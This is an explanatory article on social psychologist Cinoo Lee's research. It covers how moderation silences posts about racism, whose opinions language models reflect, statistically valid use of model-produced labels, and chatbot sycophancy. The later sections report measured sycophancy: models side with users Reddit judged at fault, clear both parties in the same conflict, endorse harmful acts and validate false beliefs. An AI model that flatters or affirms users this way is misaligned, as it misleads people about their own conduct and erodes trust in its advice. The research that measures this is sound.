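# Cinoo Lee: the career of a social psychologist who studies people and AI

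## Education, jobs and doctoral research on reactions to accounts of racism

Cinoo Lee, a social psychologist who studies artificial intelligence and human behaviour, was a Senior Applied Scientist on an incubation team at Microsoft as of May 2026. Incubation teams at large companies usually develop new products, but she does not say what hers works on.

Her doctoral research was about people who post online about experiencing racism, and about the neighbours and software that judge whether those posts may stay up. Since then she has worked mostly on language models, the programs behind chatbots, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. One of her papers measures whose opinions the models' answers reflect, and later ones examine chatbots that side too readily with their users.

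### From Rice to Microsoft

Lee earned a bachelor's degree in psychology, with honours, at Rice University in Texas, where she was a teaching assistant in developmental psychology in spring 2016. By autumn 2017 she was assisting on the introductory psychology course at Stanford University, and in summer 2019 she taught her own course in social psychology there. She completed her PhD at Stanford in 2023 and became a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford SPARQ, a behavioural science centre.

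Lee gives no dates for the fellowship or for her move to Microsoft. *Observers of social media discussions about racial discrimination condemn denial* (Sanchez, Harrington and colleagues, 2024), which she co-wrote, lists her in Stanford's psychology department. The journal accepted the paper in July 2024, so she probably moved to Microsoft between that summer and May 2026.

Lee names three mentors from her doctoral years: Jennifer Eberhardt, Hazel Markus and Dan Jurafsky. Eberhardt is a social psychologist who studies how people categorise one another by race, largely unconsciously, and the consequences of stereotypes that link race with crime. The MacArthur Foundation awarded her a fellowship for this work, as Social Science Space reported in *Stanford’s Eberhardt Receives MacArthur Fellowship* (2014). Markus studies how culture shapes the self and, through it, how people think, feel and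 act. Literal's short biography, *Hazel Rose Markus*, describes her as a pioneer of cultural psychology.

Jurafsky, a computer scientist and linguist who works on processing human language by computer, is Lee's earliest documented link to language technology. He co-authored the main paper on racism and moderation and three of Lee's later papers on language models. He was not a formal member of the dissertation committee, which included Eberhardt, Markus and the social psychologist Claude Steele.

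SPARQ stands for Social Psychological Answers to Real-World Questions. Its founders call it a "do tank" because it works with companies and public bodies on their problems. Eberhardt and Markus co-direct it. Through SPARQ, Lee worked with Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, on research that she says helped reduce incivility on the platform, though she does not say by how much.

Eberhardt's dealings with Nextdoor began earlier. According to the Mobility Partnership, of which she was a member, the company credited her research with helping it redesign a section of its site where users had been describing suspects by race alone.

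The Russell Sage Foundation, which Lee lists among her supporters, funded part of the research. Its project summary, *Double Jeopardy*, describes a $196,326 award to Eberhardt and Jurafsky for six studies of how Nextdoor users talk about race. The studies were to examine how African Americans who post about discrimination are treated and how their posts affect readers. Lee is not a named recipient, but the plan is very close to her dissertation.

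She was also a graduate fellow in technology and racial equity at Stanford in 2021–2022. According to Stanford CCSRE's *Cinoo Lee*, she intended at the time to document racial bias on a big online community platform, measure its impact and then act against it. Her dissertation follows that order.

The published research does not name the platform. Sanchez and colleagues redacted their public research plan under an agreement with the company that had supplied the posts. The platform is probably Nextdoor, given the grant and Lee's partnership with Nextdoor. Eberhardt is an unpaid member of a social media company's advisory board, which the paper lists as a competing interest, though the findings do not favor the industry.

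### How software and neighbours treat accounts of racism

Content moderation is the flagging and removal of posts by users, volunteers or software. In *Won't you be my neighbor?*, Lee (2023) asked how it affects racism disclosures, posts in which people say they have been the target of racial discrimination. She chose neighbourhood platforms because American neighbourhoods remain largely segregated by race, and a local network connects people who might otherwise seldom talk. The network also causes conflicts. A person who has experienced discrimination may then post there for support from neighbours, any of whom can report the post.

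Lee had access to millions of posts. She compared disclosures of racism with posts about bad experiences unrelated to race, and much of the argument depends on that comparison. Because both kinds of post are usually unpleasant to read, a higher rate of flagging for the racism disclosures points to something about the subject of race or the way people write about it. A comparison with ordinary posts might have shown only that people and programs flag unpleasant posts more often.

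Lee found in the dissertation that algorithms and people both censored racism disclosures more than the comparison posts. The journal paper that followed, *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2024. Of its thirteen authors, Lee, Gligorić, Kalluri and Harrington share first authorship equally. The others include Markus, Jurafsky, Eberhardt and MarYam Hamedani, SPARQ's executive director.

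To test the software, the team ran actual posts from the platform through five widely used moderation algorithms from major online companies. Such programs typically score a text for toxicity, roughly the chance that readers will find it rude or hateful, and a platform flags texts that score above a threshold it chooses. All five flagged racism disclosures disproportionately. A likely reason is that people who report an insult often have to repeat it, and a program that reacts to the words may not distinguish the report from the insult. The five included the most recent large language models at the time, so newer technology alone had not removed the problem.

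The result describes models from 2024 and earlier, which are now out of date. Other researchers found related faults in systems of about the same age. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) covers five services, including OpenAI's moderation tool and Google's Perspective, using seven datasets and nine identity groups. It compares how often each service wrongly filtered harmless text about a group with how often it wrongly filtered other text. Across the services, text about identity was more likely to be wrongly filtered.

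Neil Fasching and a colleague at the University of Pennsylvania later compared seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that some flagged hate speech which others judged acceptable. The Annenberg School for Communication, where they work, reported that the disagreement was especially large between demographic groups. Unlike Lee, they worried that hateful posts stay up and leave some communities exposed. Because models can disagree this much, testing a single algorithm would have revealed little about the others, and the 2024 paper is more convincing because all five of its algorithms erred the same way.

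Users also disproportionately flagged the disclosures. Sanchez and colleagues, summarizing the field result, add that such posts were reported and removed more often than posts about negative experiences unrelated to race. The users' flagging matters more than the software result in one respect, because a company that replaces its algorithm still has the same users.

Field data cannot show why the neighbours reacted as they did, though the outcome for the person who posted is the same whatever the reason. People who describe discrimination are often accusing someone who lives nearby, while people who describe a burst pipe are not, so some users may have been reacting to the accusation and others to the mention of race.

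*Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) is a study of how different people respond to identical online comments. Women asked for removal more often than men, and members of racial minorities more often than White participants. The predicted probability of asking for removal was 0.39 for Asian, 0.35 for Black and 0.33 for Hispanic participants. Differences in how toxic people found the comments did not explain the gap. Groups often targeted by hostility online thus tend to want more moderation, but Lee's results show that moderation also falls on people who describe such hostility. Platforms should therefore not simply moderate less, because looser rules across the board would protect these descriptions but also leave up more hostile comments.

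### Witnesses, and a reworded guideline

The 2024 team ran an experiment on Black Americans who saw someone else's account of racism suppressed. Seeing this worsened their view of the community and of their own place in it. In the dissertation, Lee had described the same kind of harm as alienation from both the community and the platform that hosts it, and alienation from the platform gives the company that runs it a commercial reason to care.

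The experiment also lets researchers attribute a difference in attitudes to the suppression itself, because they control what participants see. In the field data, people who come across removed posts might already have been unhappy with their neighbours.

Lee's dissertation proposed an "empathy intervention" as the remedy. In the 2024 paper, the remedy is to reframe the platform's guidelines on what users may post and should report. The reasoning is that a user who flags a post believes they are applying a rule, and a general rule about civility can make a neighbour's complaint of racism look like a violation. Rewording the rule may change how that user reads the post.

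The reframed guideline reduced silencing behaviour across the political spectrum. This matters in the United States because views on racism divide along party lines, and a remedy that worked on only one side would leave many people in a politically mixed neighbourhood unaffected. The measure is also cheap, but it works only on people, so a platform that lets software flag posts would have to correct the software separately. The paper claims only that the intervention "holds promise", which seems right because it is not yet known how long the effect lasts in daily use.

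The work also reached audiences outside psychology. In 2024 Lee gave a guest lecture in a Stanford computer science course on race and natural language processing, and took part in a policy roundtable of the California Civil Rights Department and a UCLA initiative that studies hate. In 2025 the paper was selected from more than 1,000 submissions for a plenary talk at IC2S2, a computational social science conference. Lee has also worked on language models with several of the paper's co-authors, studying the use of model-produced labels with Gligorić and Jurafsky, and models' opinions with Esin Durmus.

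### What one reply does to the people reading it

Most people who read a disclosure that stays up never write anything. Sanchez and colleagues studied these onlookers. Lee shares first authorship of the paper with Kiara Sanchez and Maggie Harrington. The three designed, ran and analysed the research and wrote it up, and Eberhardt helped with the ideas and commented on drafts.

The participants expected to see a random thread from a platform for neighbours. Each read a real post describing discrimination against the poster or the poster's spouse or child. The team had picked incidents that were fairly ambiguous, as much everyday racism is. The researchers wrote the single comment below the post to resemble common replies on the platform. In the main comparison, it always began with sympathy. For half of the participants, it then denied that racism was involved: "Maybe they were just looking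 out for the neighborhood's safety." For the others, it took the poster's side: "That's not how people should look out for the neighborhood's safety."

The three experiments had 267, 666 and 828 participants, about half of them Black and half White. The third was preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collected the data. This makes it harder to pick out a favorable outcome afterwards.

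Readers rated the denial as less supportive than the validating comment by about 1.6 standard deviations in the first two experiments and 0.6 in the third, which are large and medium differences by the usual conventions. Those who had read the denial were still less responsive to the poster and the target, by between 0.2 and 0.32 standard deviations. In the second and third experiments, which included the question, they also thought posts about discrimination were less valuable and less appropriate on social media, by a little under 0.2 standard deviations. These effects are small, but they came from a single comment by a stranger, and readers disapproved of it.

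The researchers then asked participants what they would write in the thread. Participants who had seen the validating comment had 82 per cent higher odds of expressing support than those who had seen the denial, and about 60 per cent lower odds of denying the racism themselves. These results deserve less weight than the ratings because the team treated this part as exploratory and had to exclude 244 blank or unusable answers.

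In the third experiment, some participants saw a denial without the opening words of sympathy. They viewed the poster about as favourably as those who saw the validating comment, perhaps because the denial's harshness put them off. The polite denial hurt the poster's standing more. But the blunt denial still made participants value posts about discrimination less, and they were much more likely to write a denial themselves than those who saw the validating comment. Moderating replies only for tone would therefore miss most of these effects.

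The team had expected White participants to be more open to the denial than Black participants but, with one exception, found no such difference in the main outcomes. People who were very concerned about racism judged the denial more severely than others did, but it shifted their attitudes toward the poster just as much. Sanchez and colleagues offer two explanations for the result among Black participants. The comment may raise the same doubt in everyone, or it may remind Black readers that others could accuse them of "playing the race card", so they ask for stronger proof before calling an incident racist. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also did not vary the commenter's race or include the mix of hostile and friendly replies that a real thread would contain.

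## Work with computer scientists on what models say and how to use their labels

As a doctoral student in psychology, Lee joined five computer scientists to measure whose views a language model's answers resemble. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to questions from American opinion polls with the answers people had given. It was an oral presentation at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year.

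Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus, Lee, Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto list Stanford as their affiliation, and Faisal Ladhak lists Columbia University. Liang and Hashimoto were computer science professors, and Santurkar and Durmus had come to Stanford as postdoctoral researchers, according to Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023). The paper does not list each author's contribution. Its conference version includes the words "Equal contribution" in a footnote, but no author's name has the matching asterisk, so the phrase is probably left over from a template.

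Lee's share of the work is therefore unknown, though psychologists did influence the project. Santurkar and colleagues thank Hazel Markus, one of Lee's mentors, for early discussions about studying human values in models and using surveys. Durmus also co-wrote the 2024 paper on racism and moderation, but neither paper explains how Lee came to work with the computer scientists.

A seed grant from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, supported Hashimoto and Durmus. It was probably the grant for research on the cultural values that models reflect, which the institute's *Seed Grant Recipients 2022* lists under Hashimoto's name. In the same round, Markus led a project on how people from different cultural backgrounds imagine AI.

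### Turning a poll into a test

Some questions have no correct answer, such as how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. Researchers can't grade a model's answers to these questions as right or wrong, but they can ask which people would have answered the same way. Pollsters have already done much of the work this requires, because they choose topics of public interest, test the wording, offer a fixed set of answers and record each respondent's age, income, religion and politics.

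The team took 1,498 questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021. Each poll had roughly 2,500 to 10,000 respondents. The team rewrote questions that referred back to earlier ones and dropped those whose wording depended on a previous answer. It then worked out how the public as a whole and each of 60 demographic groups had answered each question.

A language model produces text by giving a probability to every possible next word or symbol. The researchers showed the model a question with lettered options, ending in "Answer:", and recorded the probability of each letter. They excluded the option to refuse and rescaled the others to total 100 per cent. In the paper's example, the question about guns, the rescaled probabilities for OpenAI's text-davinci-003 were about 55 per cent for "A great deal", 45 per cent for "A fair amount" and almost nothing for the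 other two answers.

Opinion alignment is the paper's measure of how closely two such spreads of answers match:

alignment = average over all questions of [1 − W ÷ (N − 1)]

N is the number of options, excluding the refusal. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the least movement needed to turn one spread of answers into the other, counting how many steps along the scale each share has to move. Steps matter because a model that answers "A fair amount" is closer to people who answer "A great deal" than a model that answers "Not at all" is. Identical spreads score 1, and groups at opposite ends of the scale score 0.

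In an invented example, 40 per cent of people answer "A great deal", 30 per cent "A fair amount", 20 per cent "Not too much" and 10 per cent "Not at all". A model puts 70, 20, 10 and 0 per cent on the same options. To match the people, 10 percentage points must move from "A great deal" to each of the other three options, which are one, two and three steps away. W is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. Since N − 1 is 3, the alignment is 1 − 0.6 ÷ 3 = 0.8.

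A model that put 25 per cent on every option would score slightly higher here, at about 0.83, while one that put everything on the most popular answer would score 0.67. A model can therefore get a high score by spreading its probability across the options, as well as by matching how people answered.

### What the nine models' answers looked like

The models came from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the American public than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

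The scores below are for three OpenAI models. OpenAI trained ada, the smallest of the nine, and the much larger davinci only on internet text. It trained text-davinci-003 on human feedback as well, adjusting the model towards answers that people wrote or preferred.

| Group | ada | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
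| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Of the three models, text-davinci-003 was the only one that matched the very liberal better than the very conservative, and the rich better than the poor. But it matched everyone less well than davinci did, including the very liberal, and it matched conservatives worst. The paper's finding that feedback-trained models lean left is correct as a comparison between groups, but it does not mean these models represented liberals well.

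The main reason is that text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single answer, such as approval of Joe Biden. Democrats disagree with one another, but the model reproduced only the most common view among liberals and moderates. Ada, a tiny model even then, has the best scores in the table, perhaps partly because its answers were vague.

The groups that all the models matched relatively poorly included people aged 65 and over, widowed people and frequent churchgoers, though the gaps were often small. Davinci scored 0.770 for people aged 65 and over and 0.795 for those under 30, while text-davinci-003's scores for the two groups were almost equal. Santurkar and colleagues point out that, according to OpenAI's published account, hardly any of its feedback workers were over 65 and many were young graduates. That fits the shift towards educated and liberal views,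 but they could not confirm the link because the data behind OpenAI's commercial models were not public.

The lean also varied by subject. Even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, liberal on the whole, were closest to conservatives on religion.

The team then asked the models to imitate each of 22 groups on 500 questions that often divide those groups. It tried three kinds of instruction: an earlier poll question with the group's answer filled in, a short self-description, and a direct request to answer as a member of the group. For each question it counted only the instruction that worked best, which favors the models.

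All the models except ada usually came somewhat closer to the group they were imitating, but the differences between groups remained. In a brief for policymakers, Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a model that fits liberals better than conservatives. Prompting improves its imitation of both, but it still fits liberals better. Replacing survey respondents with a prompted model would therefore have carried the original imbalance into the data.

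All nine models predate GPT-4, so their scores are weak evidence about the politics of current models. The team also read answers from the probability of a first letter, which is a poor guide to what a model will answer if it writes out its reasoning first, as many current models do. People rarely give a chatbot lettered options, and the team left open whether the same leanings would appear in ordinary conversation. The results were the same with reworded prompts and reordered options, so the prompts' wording or the order of the options is unlikely to explain them.

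The researchers did not want developers to treat a high score as a goal, because the polls covered only the United States and a perfect match with American opinion would include American prejudices. "We're not saying whether either is good or bad here," Santurkar told Stanford HAI about the models' leanings.

### Correcting a model's labels with a few from people

Lee's next paper with computer scientists was about using language models to annotate text for research. Social scientists who study large collections of text need annotations, labels such as "polite" or "left-leaning" for each item. A model can label thousands of texts faster and more cheaply than people can. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic et al., 2024) sets out a way to use these labels without carrying their mistakes into the findings. Kristina Gligorić, Tijana Zrnic and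 Lee contributed equally, and their co-authors were the statistician Emmanuel Candès and Dan Jurafsky, another of Lee's mentors. All five were at Stanford. The paper appeared in 2025 at NAACL, a conference on language technology.

One of the paper's tests shows that even good labels can reverse a finding. The researchers used 2,300 news headlines about global warming and asked whether headlines with words such as "expert" or "proven" were more likely to agree that warming is a serious concern. They were less likely to agree according to the human labels, but more likely according to GPT-4o's. Yet GPT-4o agreed with people better here than in the paper's other tests, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The people who originally labelled the headlines agreed with one another about as well, averaging between 0.54 and 0.64 depending on the round of labelling.

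A model's errors are systematic. If it tends to misread headlines that contain "expert", those errors bias the comparison the researcher cares about, and adding more headlines will not help. UCLA CCPR (2025), a population research centre, warned in its announcement of a workshop on a related correction method that ignoring such errors causes substantial bias even when accuracy is above 90 per cent. Researchers will therefore still need to check labels from better models.

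The solution is to have people label some of the texts, measure how far the model was off, and apply that correction to the whole collection. To estimate an average, such as the share of polite messages, the formula is:

estimate = (1 ÷ n) × sum over all texts of [λM + (H − λM) × s ÷ p]

Here n is the number of texts, M is the model's label for a text, and H is the human label. Both labels are 1 for polite and 0 for impolite. The researcher chooses in advance the probability p of sending the text to a person, and s is 1 if a person labeled it and 0 if not. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the model.

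The probability p differs from text to text because human labels help most where the model is likely to be wrong. The researchers asked GPT-4o for a label and then for the likelihood that the label was correct. They used this stated confidence instead of the model's internal probabilities, which Lee's earlier paper had used, because training on human feedback can make the internal probabilities overconfident. As human labels came in, they trained a small statistical program to estimate how often GPT-4o was wrong at each level of confidence. The chance of sending a text to a person then rose with the square root of the predicted squared error.

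In an invented collection of 1,000 messages, the model calls 600 polite. It is confident about 750 of its labels and unsure about 250. Early checks suggest that 4 per cent of the confident labels and 36 per cent of the unsure ones are wrong. The square roots of these error rates are 0.2 and 0.6, so an unsure message should be three times as likely to be labelled by a person. With a budget of 150 human labels, p, the chance that a person labels a message, is 10 per cent for confident messages and 30 per cent for unsure ones, which gives 75 of each.

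Suppose people find three errors among the confident messages, all impolite messages that the model labelled polite. Each stands for ten messages in the collection, so the correction is −30. Among the unsure messages, they find 24 that the model wrongly labelled polite and three that it wrongly labelled impolite. The net error is 21 too many polite labels, and each stands for 3⅓ messages, so the correction is −70. With λ at 1, the estimate is 600 − 30 − 70 = 500 polite messages, or 50 per cent. A researcher who forgot the weights and applied the raw error rate from the 150 checked messages would get 44 per cent, because difficult messages are over-represented among them.

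The estimate stays valid when the model errs because s ÷ p averages exactly 1 over repeated draws, so the two terms containing M cancel on average and only the human labels remain. This holds even for a useless model, although the estimate will then be less precise. The researcher also chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the model's labels are worthless, λ falls towards 0 and they have little effect on the estimate. The same correction works for regression coefficients and other common statistics.

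This protection has one gap. If the model's stated confidence is badly misleading, people may label the wrong texts, and the result can be less precise than if the researcher had ignored the model and picked texts at random. When Gligorić and colleagues scrambled the confidence scores in the global warming test, the benefit shrank but did not disappear.

### How many human labels the method saved

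The team tested the method on five quantities from three collections that people had already labelled in full, so the right answers were known. The gains below are for 500 human labels, so a gain of 30 per cent means that the method gave the same precision as 650 human labels used alone. The "even sampling" column shows an existing method that also combines human and model labels but randomly picks the texts that people label. The last column shows how often a 90 per cent confidence interval contained the right answer when researchers used only GPT-4o's labels. This figure should be about 90 per cent.

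| Quantity | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, even sampling | Interval correct, model labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging and politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| "We" words and politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Affirming words and agreement on warming | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 64% | 61% | 90% |

With the new method, researchers needed about 250 to 750 human labels to match the precision of 1,000. Its intervals contained the right answer at least 91 per cent of the time.

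These results are very strong evidence against relying on model labels alone, which gave sound intervals for only one quantity in five. The evidence that using the model's confidence reduces the number of human labels needed is weaker. The even-sampling method also fixed λ at 1, so it could not rely less on the model's labels when they were poor. In the politeness tests, the new method favoured texts that carried more information about the coefficient, whatever the model's confidence, and this may account for much of the 319 per cent. For right-leaning articles, the two methods were practically equal.

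The savings may also be smaller on new material. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* tested GPT-4 on 27 annotation tasks, using password-protected data because models have probably seen public datasets in training. The labels were generally good, but their quality varied widely from task to task. Lee and the other authors used public datasets, which GPT-4o may have seen before. That could have inflated the savings, but it does not affect the validity of the estimates.

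A more basic limit is that the method treats human labels as the truth. The authors acknowledge that annotators are biased and often disagree. In Lee's doctoral research, neighbours disproportionately flagged accounts of racism. If annotators judged such posts in the same way, the method's estimates would be precise and statistically valid but would reflect their prejudice. Researchers who use the method still have to decide whose labels to collect, which is close to the question the 2023 paper asked about models. Gligorić and colleagues cite that paper when they advise against using models as substitutes for human data.

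Lee lists a tutorial based on the method, *Bridging Human and LLM Annotations for Statistically Valid Computational Social Science*, at IC2S2 in 2025. It introduced social scientists to the method through exercises with code and open datasets. Gligorić used the same title for a lecture at Johns Hopkins University in spring 2026. Another Johns Hopkins lecture, *NLP for studying human behavior*, by Gligorić, Lee and Zrnic, gives Lee's affiliation as Microsoft.

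## Research on chatbots that take the user's side

In 2025 Lee, then a postdoctoral fellow, began publishing with Myra Cheng, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, on sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user too much. Cheng took up the subject after learning that undergraduates were using AI to draft break-up messages, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). Jurafsky, Lee's former mentor, is the last author of both main papers.

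Earlier research mostly tested whether a model would go along with a user's factual mistake, such as the belief that Nice is the capital of France. When someone asks whether they treated a partner unfairly, there is no such fact to check. The team therefore defined social sycophancy as sycophancy towards the user's actions and self-image. It can occur even when a model disagrees with the user. If someone writes that they think they did something wrong, the reply "you did what was right for you" contradicts them but still flatters them.

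### Reddit's verdicts as a yardstick

In *ELEPHANT* (2026), Cheng, Sunny Yu, Lee, Pranav Khadpe, Lujain Ibrahim and Jurafsky turned this idea into a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. Cheng and Yu share first authorship. The team released a preprint in 2025 before publishing the paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

The theory comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who used the word "face" for the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. A reply can protect a user's face by affirming it or by avoiding any challenge to it. The benchmark measures three such behaviours by comparing models' replies with people's. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the 11 models' average rates were much higher:

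| Behaviour | What counts | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Affirming the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Indirectness | Hedged or vague suggestions instead of clear advice | 84% | 21% |
| Framing | Accepting the user's assumptions without question | 88% | 60% |

A model's score is its rate minus the human rate, so the average validation score here is 50 percentage points. GPT-4o labelled the replies, and three experts checked 450 of its labels. Its labels matched the experts' majority view at least 83 per cent of the time. The two largest gaps are probably too wide for labelling errors to explain. The team got similar scores when it used other models as judges.

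The harder cases came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and readers vote on the answers. The team took 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and used the top-voted comment as the human reply. In one post, a man had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. GPT-4o sided with him, replying that his actions seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

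On these posts, the models protected the poster's face 46 percentage points more often than the commenters did. The exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which validated posters about as often as people did and accepted their framing less often.

Top-voted Reddit comments are blunt, and a friend might have been gentler. A model may also disagree with Reddit because it applies different moral rules. To separate flattery from moral disagreement, the team selected 1,591 conflicts in which the forum had judged the poster not at fault, and used GPT-4o to rewrite each story from the other party's side. A model that applies its rules consistently should not clear whichever party is asking. On average, the models cleared both parties in 48 per cent of the conflicts. The rate was 15 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini, 22 per cent for GPT-5 and 68 per cent for the smallest Llama model.

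This is the benchmark's best evidence, because it does not depend on Reddit users having judged correctly. The 48 per cent may still be somewhat too high. The models could answer only that the user was or was not at fault, so a model that blamed neither party would have had to answer "not at fault" to both. Each story also gave only one side, and some of the rewritten versions might have persuaded a human reader too.

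Cheng and colleagues looked for a cause of sycophancy in preference datasets, which developers use to train models and which contain pairs of replies with one marked as better. Among replies to advice questions, 38 per cent of the preferred ones were validating, compared with 33 per cent of the rejected ones, and 58 per cent were indirect, compared with 54 per cent. Because these differences are small, the datasets are unlikely to fully explain sycophancy unless training greatly amplifies small preferences.

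The remedies had mixed results. When the researchers told models to be less validating where appropriate, the models tended to either stop validating users almost everywhere or hardly change. Rewriting the user's question in the third person helped a little. Retraining a small Llama model on less affirming replies sharply reduced validation and indirectness but had little effect on framing.

In an independent study, *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) point out that Cheng's team derived the benchmark's categories from theory without testing whether people perceive them as distinct. The Toronto researchers had 877 people rate chatbot conversations and identified three components of sycophancy: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Hedging was on their initial list, but none of the final scale's eight questions covers it. Readers may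 therefore not see indirectness, the category with the largest gap in ELEPHANT, as sycophantic.

Rehani and colleagues also found that people who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic tended to rate it as more empathetic. Training a chatbot to be less sycophantic may also make it seem less empathetic.

### What "49 per cent more often" means

*Science* published the second paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, on 26 March 2026 and, according to Lee, put it on the cover. Lee is its second author, after Cheng and before Khadpe, Yu, Dyllan Han and Jurafsky. Cheng, Lee and colleagues used the same 11 models but a narrower measure: whether a reply explicitly endorses what the user did or plans to do.

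They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. According to the paper's own numbers, this is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. On general advice questions, people endorsed the user's action in 39 per cent of replies that took a clear position. The models' average was 48 points higher, at about 87 per cent, more than twice the human rate.

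The models judged the poster not to be at fault in 51 per cent of the 2,000 Reddit posts. The human rate was zero because the team had chosen posts that the forum decided against the poster, so a ratio cannot be calculated. The 49 per cent figure is roughly the average of the gap on these posts and the gap on general advice. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* was among the reports that presented the figure as a ratio, and so understated the difference on general advice.

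The measure also leaves out most replies. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported the counts for general advice in the preprint they had released under the same title in October. They set aside between 57 and 86 per cent of each model's replies, and 68 per cent of people's, because these endorsed the action only implicitly or took no position. Human checkers could not reliably tell those two kinds apart. When all replies are counted, explicit endorsements make up about 25 per cent of the models' replies and 12 per cent of people's. The models still endorse users about twice as often as people do, but Mistral-7B and Qwen no longer differ noticeably from people.

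A third collection held 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47 per cent of these, again counting only clear positions. This collection had no human comparison. The models differed widely, and in the preprint Qwen endorsed 22 per cent and DeepSeek 71 per cent.

### Three experiments on users

The rest of the *Science* paper is about how such replies affect people. In three preregistered experiments, 2,405 participants read replies from an AI or chatted with one. The AI either took the user's side or found the user at fault.

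Two experiments used written stories adapted from Reddit posts. In one story, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants imagined being the person in the story and read one reply. The first experiment also varied the reply's tone, making it either warm and personal or neutral and machine-like. The second used only the neutral text, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written it and others that an AI had.

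In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives. The team admitted only people who had experienced something very similar to one of four situations, such as leaving someone out of a party or upsetting a partner by seeing an ex. Each participant exchanged eight rounds of messages with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. They told both to be polite and empathetic.

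Afterwards participants rated how far they had been in the right, how willing they were to repair the relationship, and the AI itself. The measure of willingness to repair combined three statements: that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic replies, in points on a scale of 0 to 7 for trust and 1 to 7 for the other measures.

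| Outcome | Stories, tone varied (804 people) | Stories, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Wish to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

In the live chat, participants' belief that they were right was about 25 per cent higher with the sycophantic version, and their willingness to repair the relationship was about 10 per cent lower. These effects are smaller than in the stories, perhaps because people already have firm views about their own disputes, but they are more informative because the participants had something at stake.

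But the live chat does not show that the AI misled anyone. The team chose morally ambiguous conflicts, and no outsiders judged who was at fault, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right.

Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author changed the effect on these judgements, although participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that sycophantic replies work by narrowing attention to the user. In the live chat, the sycophantic version mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than 10 per cent of its messages. However, the researchers' instructions shaped those messages, so this figure does not show how often an ordinary chatbot omits the other person's point of view.

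The experiment that varied the reply's supposed source is the main addition since the October preprint, which had 1,604 participants. The headline figure changed from 50 to 49 per cent, and the claim that "anyone" can be susceptible became "almost anyone".

According to the author note, Lee helped conceive the research, design its methods, write the first draft and edit the paper. Cheng ran the experiments and the analysis. Lee's part was close to a social psychologist's usual work, and the outcomes resemble those of Lee's earlier experiments on how one comment changes what readers think and intend to do.

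### Lee's public statements

Lee joined Cheng on a call with reporters before publication. The Associated Press still described Lee as a postdoctoral fellow that month, so Lee probably moved to Microsoft in spring 2026.

Lee told reporters that a more neutral delivery of the same content had made no difference. "So it's really about what the AI tells you about your actions," Lee said, as quoted by O'Brien (2026) in *AI is so sycophantic there’s a Reddit channel called ‘AITA’*. The experiment supports this for participants' judgements of themselves, although tone did slightly affect their moral trust in the AI.

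Developers have a harder time separating tone from content. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), in *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, report that training chatbots to sound warmer made them 40 per cent more likely to validate users' false beliefs. A company that wants only a friendlier voice may therefore get a more sycophantic model. A neutral voice doesn't protect users from sycophancy either. In an experiment described in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, compliments made participants suspicious of a chatbot that changed its opinions to match theirs, but many found it more authentic when it didn't compliment them.

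Lee also said the implications could be "even more critical for kids and teenagers", who are still learning to tolerate conflict and to recognise when they are wrong. The concern is reasonable, but the experiments, whose participants had an average age of 38, did not test it.

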